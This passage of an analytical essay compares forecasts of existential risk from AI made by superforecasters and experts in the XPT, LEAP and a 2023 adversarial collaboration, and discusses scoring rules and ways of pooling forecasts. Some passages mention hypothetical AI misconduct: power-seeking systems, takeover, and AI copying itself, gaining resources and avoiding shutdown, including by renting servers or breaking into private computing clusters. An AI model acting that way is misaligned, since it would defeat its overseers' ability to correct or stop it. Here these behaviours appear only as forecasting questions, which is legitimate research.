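These can be quite different numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the forecaster expects 60% of panellists to pick the rapid scenario, because some will always disagree about what they have lived through. If it isn't, 20% will pick it anyway. The expected share is then

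$$0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 28\%$$

The forecaster should answer 28%, but a reader who takes that as the probability of rapid progress will overestimate it by eight points. The answer would equal the probability if the panellists were certain to agree, but nothing in the survey suggests that they are.

The word "best" was also a problem, because a scenario can be the closest of three descriptions to the truth without being very close to it. Even a correct probability would only have been the chance that the rapid-progress scenario fits better than the other two. The institute accepted this criticism and promised to correct the report.

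*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recommends avoiding the confusion between shares and probabilities by asking directly how likely each level of progress is. It also suggests that many respondents misread the long, complicated question and gave the probability they thought the institute wanted. If so, nobody can work out what the 23% measures. The institute changed its wording to match what it had asked, but it defended the question because a vote by panellists in 2030 can settle it, while it isn't obvious who would settle "Was progress rapid?" It also maintained that the problem doesn't affect the report's major findings.

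The defence is reasonable for scoring, since a question that can be settled is useful as long as people don't report its answer as something else. The mistake doesn't affect the ninth wave's catastrophe forecasts, because those forecasters were told to assume a scenario and didn't have to say how likely it was. It does affect any single estimate made by weighting the slow and rapid figures with the 28% and 23%. The experts' forecast with no assumption about progress, 5% by 2100, is a better single estimate.

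### Disagreement among people with good records

Forecasters with good records disagree about the risk from AI. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 0.38%. In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, Samotsvety, a small team whose members had done very well in public forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals that their makers didn't intend) at 25% by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first.

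Samotsvety's 25% is for takeover and the 0.38% is for extinction, so they aren't directly comparable. But a takeover that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years would count as an AI catastrophe, and the median superforecaster gave all AI catastrophes combined only a 2.13% chance. To agree with Samotsvety, that superforecaster would have to put about 23% on takeovers that fall short of that threshold. This is possible, since the XPT had no question about them, but it would be an odd combination of beliefs.

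A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also found the two sets of forecasts hard to compare, but thought the difference was large enough to show a real disagreement. The commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the question and knew more about the technology. Both are plausible reasons to prefer their forecast, but they concern expertise rather than track records.

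The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI shows how careful people can end up so far apart. Carlsmith broke the route to catastrophe by 2070 into steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. Hadshar reports the first four:

- People become able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation, at a price that makes sense: 65%.
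- There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
- It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, of more than a trillion dollars, say: 65%.

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \approx 13.5\%$$

Hadshar lists this figure, rounded to 14%, beside the XPT's forecasts of AI catastrophe. The comparison is loose because a trillion dollars of damage is far less severe than 800 million deaths. Carlsmith's final estimate for existential catastrophe was about 5%, which implies a roughly 37% chance that trillion-dollar damage grows into a permanent loss of human control that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

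None of the four probabilities looks extreme, but a forecaster who accepts the argument's structure and halves each one gets about 0.8% instead of 13.5%. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, later asked a group of superforecasters to put their own probabilities on Carlsmith's premises. Their overall estimate was well below Carlsmith's, while Samotsvety's was several times higher than his. One premise concerns how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, a technical question about machines that didn't exist when these forecasters answered it. A good record on oil prices and elections doesn't help much in choosing between 20% and 40% for that premise.

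## Why did months of argument not close the gap?

The superforecasters and experts in the XPT argued for four months and finished about as far apart as they had started. If a superforecaster thinks an AI expert is intelligent, honest and well informed, the expert's estimate of 3% is a reason to doubt 0.38%, and the expert has the same kind of reason to doubt 3%. People who share what they know and trust each other's judgement should therefore move closer together. When they don't, an outsider who wants to use either group's number as evidence needs to know what is stopping them.

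McCluskey and other critics blamed the tournament's choice of experts and its large number of questions. The organisers ran a second study partly to test those complaints.

### The 2023 collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to pin down why they disagree. It lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers found them through a wider search and recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Participants debated online and met in pairs for moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent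 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this more narrowly than Ord does, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. A future in which AI systems rule over a large and prosperous population would not count.

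The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised one, but the sceptics' arguments contributed little to the change. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Another, who had not become more optimistic about AI, went from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take over without killing everyone, an outcome that the definition leaves out.

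Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. One doubled theirs because most other people's were higher, as the argument from mutual trust implies they should, but their final forecast was still only 0.02%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the groups still disagreed. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group described the other's case much as that group did itself. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed one omission. The sceptics left out the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, which came first on the concerned group's own list.

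### Events that would change their minds

The organisers also wanted to find "cruxes", events that people would see by 2030 and that would shift their forecasts for 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and what they would think of the long-term risk if it happened. These are some of the medians, for groups that started at 0.1% and 25%:

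| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (sceptics) | Chance of it (concerned) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
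| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

The question in the first row, which depends on tests by METR, an organisation that checks AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group, did most to bring people together. Take a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. The sceptic would barely move whatever the testers found. The concerned participant would go up to 30.5% if they found these abilities and down to 19.4% if they didn't. The gap would therefore grow to 30.3 points or shrink to 19.2. Combining the pair's own estimates gives a 22.2% chance of the finding, so the expected gap is

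$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7 \text{ points}$$

That is one point less than the 22.7 they started with. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5%. Most of the reduction would come from the concerned group becoming less worried as years passed without the dangerous abilities appearing.

The updates are small partly because of arithmetic. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* the crux, a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later:

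$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Someone at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%. During a call, one sceptic guessed that there was a 50% chance they would change their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They realised this meant their forecast was already too low, so they raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again, to 0.0001%.

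The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said their own forecasts wouldn't move at all if those researchers changed their minds. "They seem to think very differently to me", one said. In one pair, the organisers expected the answer to widen the gap from 30 points to about 33.

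Some events that sound dramatic would also matter little. The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems, with a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judging whether AI had supplied the key pieces of a solution. The participants estimated that a yes would change their probabilities of AI catastrophe very little, leaving the sceptics at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%.

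The METR question stays open until the end of 2030, and its wording may make it hard to resolve. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked what counts as avoiding shutdown. It might be enough for an AI system to rent servers from several companies and restart itself when one copy goes down, or the system might have to break into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder.

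People may also be poor judges of how new events would change their forecasts. The concerned group estimated the risk if two AI disasters of increasing size happened. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. They also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of how policymakers were reacting.

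### Timing and the burden of proof

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies would adopt the technology slowly or decide against it.

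The groups' forecasts were closer over a thousand years, but they agreed less than the totals suggest because they had different harms in mind. For a set of bad outcomes (extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low average well-being), the concerned group's median forecasts implied a 40% chance by 3023, and the sceptics' implied 30%. The concerned group gave a 35% chance before 2100, while the sceptics gave 7.6% before 2100 and 20% after 2200. The concerned group's most likely outcome before 2100 was AI intentionally causing extinction, at 12%. The sceptics gave that 0.02%, and their most likely outcome was people using AI to do great harm, for instance through a surveillance state, at 4%.

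The disagreement about dates reflected a deeper one about the burden of proof. The sceptics thought extinction required many things to all go wrong, while the concerned group thought survival required many things to all go right. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance, all five happen about 3% of the time. The risk of extinction is then about 3% if extinction requires all five steps, and about 97% if survival does. The estimate depends almost entirely on which outcome a person treats as the default.

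Both defaults have precedents. The sceptics started from the world's usual slow pace of change, and the concerned group from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned side has to rely on long theoretical arguments because it is predicting a break with history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is "an extremely strong signal" that the concerned side's argument isn't good enough.

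That reply has some force, but it would have more if the organisers had picked superforecasters at random. They picked people who still put the risk below 1% after four months of the XPT, so the sceptical group excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded.

### Conditional trees

The existing cruxes explain little of the gap, but better questions might explain more. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named a plausible event, often by 2030, that would change the estimate. Assuming that event had happened, they named another for a later date, and so on. The result is a tree of events in which each branch ends in a new probability of extinction.

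The team turned the answers into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters, all veterans of the 2023 collaboration, make quick forecasts on them. A shortlist then went to the superforecasters and 11 concerned experts for fuller forecasts. To rank the questions, the team calculated each one's value of information, the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster expects from learning the answer:

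$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C), P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C), P(U)\big)$$

Here *D* is the expected gain from switching from an old probability *p* to a new one *q*, if *q* is right:

$$D(q, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A question scores well if its answer is uncertain and would matter. One question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, travelling, using the internet or reaching their money. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. If it didn't happen, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05%. The value of information is then

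$$0.005 \times 0.367 + 0.995 \times 0.00015 \approx 0.0020$$

For one of the eight superforecasters, learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction would be worth 0.0079, and this question is worth 25% of that maximum. The average across all eight was 3.55%, so the other seven averaged about 0.5%. This one superforecaster's opinion put the question at the top of the group's list for 2030.

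The superforecasters rated the interview-based questions for 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. That figure is very rough because it comes from eight raters and includes a few extreme answers. Also, people who write questions for those sites aren't usually trying to predict extinction.

Even very bad news would not have raised the superforecasters' estimates to the level of the concerned experts'. In a later survey, seven superforecasters considered combinations of four alarming events. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94%. It rose to 6.21% if AI had killed more than a million people without an effective response and experts thought that extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible. If all four events happened, it rose to roughly 10%, still below the concerned experts' average of about 17%, which did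 not assume any of the events.

The groups also interpreted the same outcome differently. The question the experts found most informative was whether the world would still have no demonstrably aligned AGI by 2070. On average, the experts would be more worried in a world without one, and the superforecasters slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this outcome as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all.

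### Bias or different starting points

Karger and colleagues argue that the XPT's stalemate would be puzzling if people were methodically weighing the evidence, but less so if they look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when a bad score is less likely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

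A rival explanation is that the two sides reasoned properly from different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A sceptic at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, and a concerned person at 25% has odds of 1 to 3. If both see evidence that is ten times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe, the sceptic goes to about 1% and the concerned person to 77%, so the gap between them triples even though both reasoned correctly. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would take them to 0.01% and 3%. Rosenberg and colleagues lean towards this explanation, noting that discussion and online comments gave participants little new evidence about AI.

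The extreme long-range forecasts fit both explanations. Someone who expects the danger to begin when AI surpasses people would give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The overestimates of other people's forecasts are better evidence of bias, because a person can hold an unusual view and know that it is unusual. The XPT rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range answers, so this mistake lowered their rewards. But people who mostly talk to others who share their worries could make the same mistake without looking for confirmation.

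The 2023 study is evidence against a strong version of the bias account, because someone looking only for confirmation would not have gone from 60% to 30% in two months on encouraging news. Different priors can't be the whole explanation either, because learning that a capable person starts from another prior is a reason to reconsider one's own. For the gap to stay this wide, the participants also had to doubt each other's judgement on this subject, and the sceptics' indifference to what alignment researchers might conclude suggests that they did. More debate is unlikely to remove that doubt. A record of accurate forecasts about AI might do more, because it would give each side a reason to trust the other without first accepting its arguments.

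## Does accuracy on short-term questions carry over to catastrophe?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published the participants' scores in September 2025. The participants had also forecast human extinction in the tournament. If the most accurate of them had mostly been sceptical about AI risk, or mostly worried about it, outsiders would have had a reason to prefer that side's estimate for 2100.

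### The first 38 answers

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most accurate group scored 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant and would move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile. Accuracy on these questions therefore depended on some kind of skill, and the two groups had similar amounts of it.

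The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, more than five times the gap between the groups. On these questions, combining many people's forecasts mattered much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster.

Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The medians did not beat the trend rule either, and there is only weak evidence that they did slightly better than the no-change rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule gives human extinction a probability of zero, so a forecaster could score well on questions like these without any insight into extinction.

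The institute also divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about risk were all close to zero. One explanation is that skill at short-term questions has nothing to do with judging extinction. Another is that 38 questions measure skill too crudely to reveal a connection. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to

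$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.15$$

and chance could easily hide much of that among fewer than 170 people. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned shortly before the XPT that tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The superforecasters' earlier records are real, but in the tournament that produced the 0.38% and 3% estimates, they did not score measurably better than the experts. This undercuts an argument from the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, where one contributor said everyone should revise their views on AI risk because Tetlock's earlier work had shown that superforecasters predict much better than experts.

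### Four questions about AI

The overall tie hides a difference on the questions closest to the subject. Four of them asked how soon AI would reach certain results: scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Both groups expected slower progress. This is how much probability they gave to what happened:

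| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster's view over another's. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply:

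$$2.30 \times 3.47 \times 2.16 \times 3.74 \approx 65$$

Someone who had begun with no preference between the groups' views of AI progress would now favour the experts' by 65 to 1.

But the questions were far from independent. The same few companies built the systems that did well on all four, using the same methods and rapidly growing amounts of computing power. A forecaster who had known in 2022 that language models were about to improve quickly would have raised all four forecasts. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives the whole set of results a chance of about one in 32,000, which few of them would have accepted as their opinion.

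At the opposite extreme, if each group had thought the four results would either all happen or all fail, and had given the whole set its average probability, the four results would count as a single surprise. The ratio would then be 24.6 to 9.7, or about 2.5 to 1. The true figure lies between 2.5 and 65, probably closer to 2.5, because fast progress in general explains most of what the four results have in common.

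The climate questions are a reason not to read too much into the experts' lead. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own fields, and in AI they happened to be right. If so, they would be a better guide to the pace of AI, but not necessarily better judges of evidence.

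A larger test is an XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

### Forecasts made since 2025

The XPT's participants finished before ChatGPT appeared, which might excuse their errors, but forecasts from 2025 were also off. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to eighteen.

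Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion in July.

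The experts were also badly wrong on some questions. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd's review is less rigorous than the institute's. Todd picked the topics, compared central estimates with results instead of applying a scoring rule, and had publicly argued that AI would advance quickly. In a separate forecasting survey analyzed by Epoch AI, respondents, many of whom worked in AI, made only modest errors over a short horizon, but their larger errors were also underestimates. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and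 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. They were 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This gives some support to the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, who had argued that society would be slow to adopt even very capable AI. Forecasters have been wrong mainly about how well AI does on tests, but catastrophe also depends on what people let it do in the world. Forecasters have been surprised less often about that so far, although AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most had expected.

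If recent accuracy about AI were the only test, the heads of AI companies would be the people to trust, a result few advocates of weighting forecasts by track record intended. These executives' businesses depend on rapid progress, so they might have predicted it whatever the evidence and been right by luck.

### What a corrected timeline would change

If superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction because they thought powerful AI was far away, their estimates should rise now that it looks closer. In the survey after the XPT, assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. It also raised the experts' median from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six. On a logarithmic scale, the assumption closed about a fifth of the gap.

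Hadshar also reports answers to a version of the question that assumed "transformative AI", meaning a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. The superforecasters again said 1%, but the experts said 3%, half their earlier estimate. The gap between the two groups therefore depends heavily on which future the question describes.

The follow-up question asked about "human extinction" without saying that AI had to cause it. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%. Some of the apparent rise from 0.225% may therefore reflect the chance of extinction from other causes, and assuming powerful AI may have changed the superforecasters' estimates less than it appears.

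The figures also allow a rough estimate of what a sceptic should believe today. If we treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's opinions, that person can't have given artificial general intelligence by 2070 more than a 22.5% chance in 2022, because 22.5% of 1% is already the full 0.225%. Opinions about timing have since changed a great deal. In the eighth wave of LEAP, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists would agree that such AI exists. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, and the experts gave a 75% chance that it would happen by 2065.

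Those answers put the experts' chance of artificial general intelligence by 2065 at about 60% (80% of 75%), and the superforecasters, with their earlier median date, probably think much the same. The definitions differ, since LEAP's covers only non-physical work, but the calculation gives a sense of scale:

$$0.60 \times 1\% = 0.6\%$$

The sceptic's estimate nearly triples but is still well below the 2% that the experts gave before making any assumption about AI. Applying the same 60% to the experts' conditional estimate gives 3.6%, six times the sceptic's figure. The two groups now agree about when powerful AI will arrive, so timing can't explain the remaining disagreement. Sceptics in the 2023 collaboration likewise thought AI would very probably surpass people in most fields by 2100, but still put the risk near 0.1%.

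This calculation assumes that the superforecasters' 1% was a careful estimate. They were imagining a world they considered unlikely, and they might think harder about it if they learned it was near. A forecaster who badly misjudged how fast language models would improve could also have misjudged how dangerous they would be. That is a reason for the forecaster to be less certain, but it doesn't show what their new estimate should be.

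### Forecasts over decades

The 38 questions resolved in less than three years. To find out whether forecasters are also accurate decades ahead, researchers have to score old forecasts, and few of those can be scored. Luke Muehlhauser searched for such forecasts for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Some were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or millions. Precise forecasts often can't be checked now because the statistics no longer exist or the sources disagree.

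Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so we can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident or well calibrated. Usually nobody had recorded a simple rule's predictions for comparison or planned to check the results. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study from the researchers behind one of the more transparent reviews of past forecasts, but learned little from that either.

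Muehlhauser points out that only a few of the ten-year forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 study of experts had come due when the book appeared. Many people nonetheless cite the study as proof that forecasts more than five years ahead are no better than guesses. Tetlock and colleagues scored the remaining forecasts in 2022. Their study is the best evidence available on the question, though they describe its methods as poor. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country.

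The participants estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers over 5, 10 and 25 years, as India, Pakistan and North Korea did. Specialists in nuclear weapons had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others (lower is better). When participants thought a country more likely than not to declare itself a nuclear power, the specialists were wrong 23% of the time and the others 45%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up, reports that at any level of caution the specialists caught more real cases for the same number of false alarms. On changes to national borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage.

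The nuclear result gives some support to the view that knowledge of a subject helps over decades. It is less useful for choosing between 3% and 0.38%. The answer scale went up in steps of 10 points, and Tetlock and colleagues told participants to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. About 65% of all answers were zero. An expert who thought the chance was 3% and a superforecaster who thought it was 0.38% would both have answered zero and received the same score.

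In 1997, participants also forecast the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, an event closer to catastrophe than a weapons test:

| Chance of nuclear war within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better record so far, since no such nuclear war had happened by 2022. But they had given that outcome an 89% chance and the others had given it 82%, so it is very weak evidence that the specialists' forecast was better. The two groups also gave nearly the same forecasts for 2047 and 2097, which are still to come. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who forecast better in the past can't reduce the uncertainty about nuclear war later this century.

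The similar answers for 100 years came from different reasoning. If the risk is constant, a 5% chance over ten years becomes

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

over a hundred, which is exactly what the specialists said. The others' 13% should have grown to 75%, but they said 42%. Someone asked only about the year 2097 would have seen no difference between a group whose forecasts fitted together and one whose forecasts didn't. Comparing a forecaster's estimates for several dates, as the XPT's questions for 2030, 2050 and 2100 allow, reveals more about their reasoning than any single number.

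Tetlock and colleagues also calculated how the forecasters would have scored if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' average Brier score on the question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73, and the logarithmic score would have penalized them more heavily. People who give low probabilities to disasters look like the best forecasters in every period without a disaster. This is as true of superforecasters as of nuclear specialists, and it will remain true whether the actual risk from AI is 0.38% or 3%.

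### The case for preferring superforecasters anyway

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy, weighs the benefits of faster research against the danger that it helps someone engineer a pandemic. The answer depends on which of the XPT's two groups is right, so Clancy had to choose between their forecasts. He preferred the superforecasters', and most of his reasons also apply to AI.

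In the XPT, the people who best predicted what others would say gave lower estimates of extinction. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst-scoring fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy reasons that people who can predict their opponents' views probably understand their opponents' arguments. Hadshar reports the same pattern for extinction caused by AI, which the best-scoring fifth of AI experts put at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole.

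That 0.24% is the median of five people. A simpler explanation for the pattern is also available, since people tend to assume others think as they do. A participant who puts extinction at 32% will probably overestimate everyone else's answer and score badly, even if 32% is correct. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts.

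Clancy also suspects the experts of general pessimism. The XPT asked participants how likely natural disasters, such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, were to kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI gave this a 0.14% chance, and the least worried third gave it 0.01%. Views on AI should have little bearing on asteroids, so some of the difference must come from temperament. Clancy argues that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophe, whereas optimists have no special reason to enter forecasting tournaments, and that optimists who do enter lose points until they correct their optimism.

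This is a good argument about why people become experts, but it is less convincing about superforecasters. Tournaments correct optimism about elections and oil prices, but not about events that almost never happen. The median superforecaster put the natural risk at 0.05%, roughly a third of the worried group's figure and five times the unworried group's, so by that standard neither temperament was reliable. Studying a danger doesn't always make people exaggerate it, either. The nuclear specialists in the long-range study overestimated the spread of weapons less than the other participants did, though Tetlock and colleagues had expected professional interest to make them overestimate it more.

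Clancy finds some support in the few direct comparisons of experts and generalists. In a study of development programmes that reported results after two to nine years, academics and superforecasters predicted the effects equally well, but superforecasters were better at estimating their own uncertainty. In another study, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that particular groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, while apparently one attack occurred.

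One attack fits the low estimates better, but not by much. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, a forecast of 2.75 attacks implies a 24% chance of seeing one or none, and exactly one attack is only about twice as likely under the low estimates as under the middle ones. Clancy admits that this isn't much evidence.

Overall, Clancy put the chance that the superforecasters were right at about three in four. That was in December 2023, before the XPT's AI questions resolved. A reader who started from those odds and applied the weakest reading of the four AI results, 2.5 to 1 for the experts, would now be at 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. This treats being right about the speed of AI as the same thing as being right about extinction, which is generous to the experts given that accuracy and beliefs about risk were uncorrelated. It also matters less than it seems. At 75% confidence in the superforecasters,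 the average of the two groups' extinction estimates is

$$0.75 \times 0.38\% + 0.25 \times 3\% \approx 1.0\%$$

and at 55% it is about 1.6%. Even in the first case, nearly three-quarters of the total comes from the experts' 3%, the estimate that the reader considers probably wrong.

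## How much does the answer depend on how forecasts are combined?

The XPT's two groups put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% and 3%, which average 1.69%. The geometric mean of odds, another common way to combine forecasts, gives 1.07%. Extremising, an adjustment that has improved forecasts in geopolitical tournaments, then lowers 1.07% to 0.11%. The highest of these combined figures is fifteen times the lowest, although all three come from the same two estimates.

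### The formulas

The mean of *n* people's probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is their sum divided by *n*. The median is the middle value when they are sorted, or the average of the two middle values if *n* is even.

The geometric mean of odds works on odds, $o = p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. It multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability:

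$$o = \left(o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_n\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so some papers call it the log-odds mean.

A weighted pool gives some forecasters more influence than others. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and can come from past scores:

$$p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

Forecasts can also be combined by taking a weighted average of the logarithms of their odds. Extremising then raises the combined odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. With an exponent of 1.5, 70% becomes 78%, and 3% becomes 0.54%.

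### Six forecasts from Samotsvety

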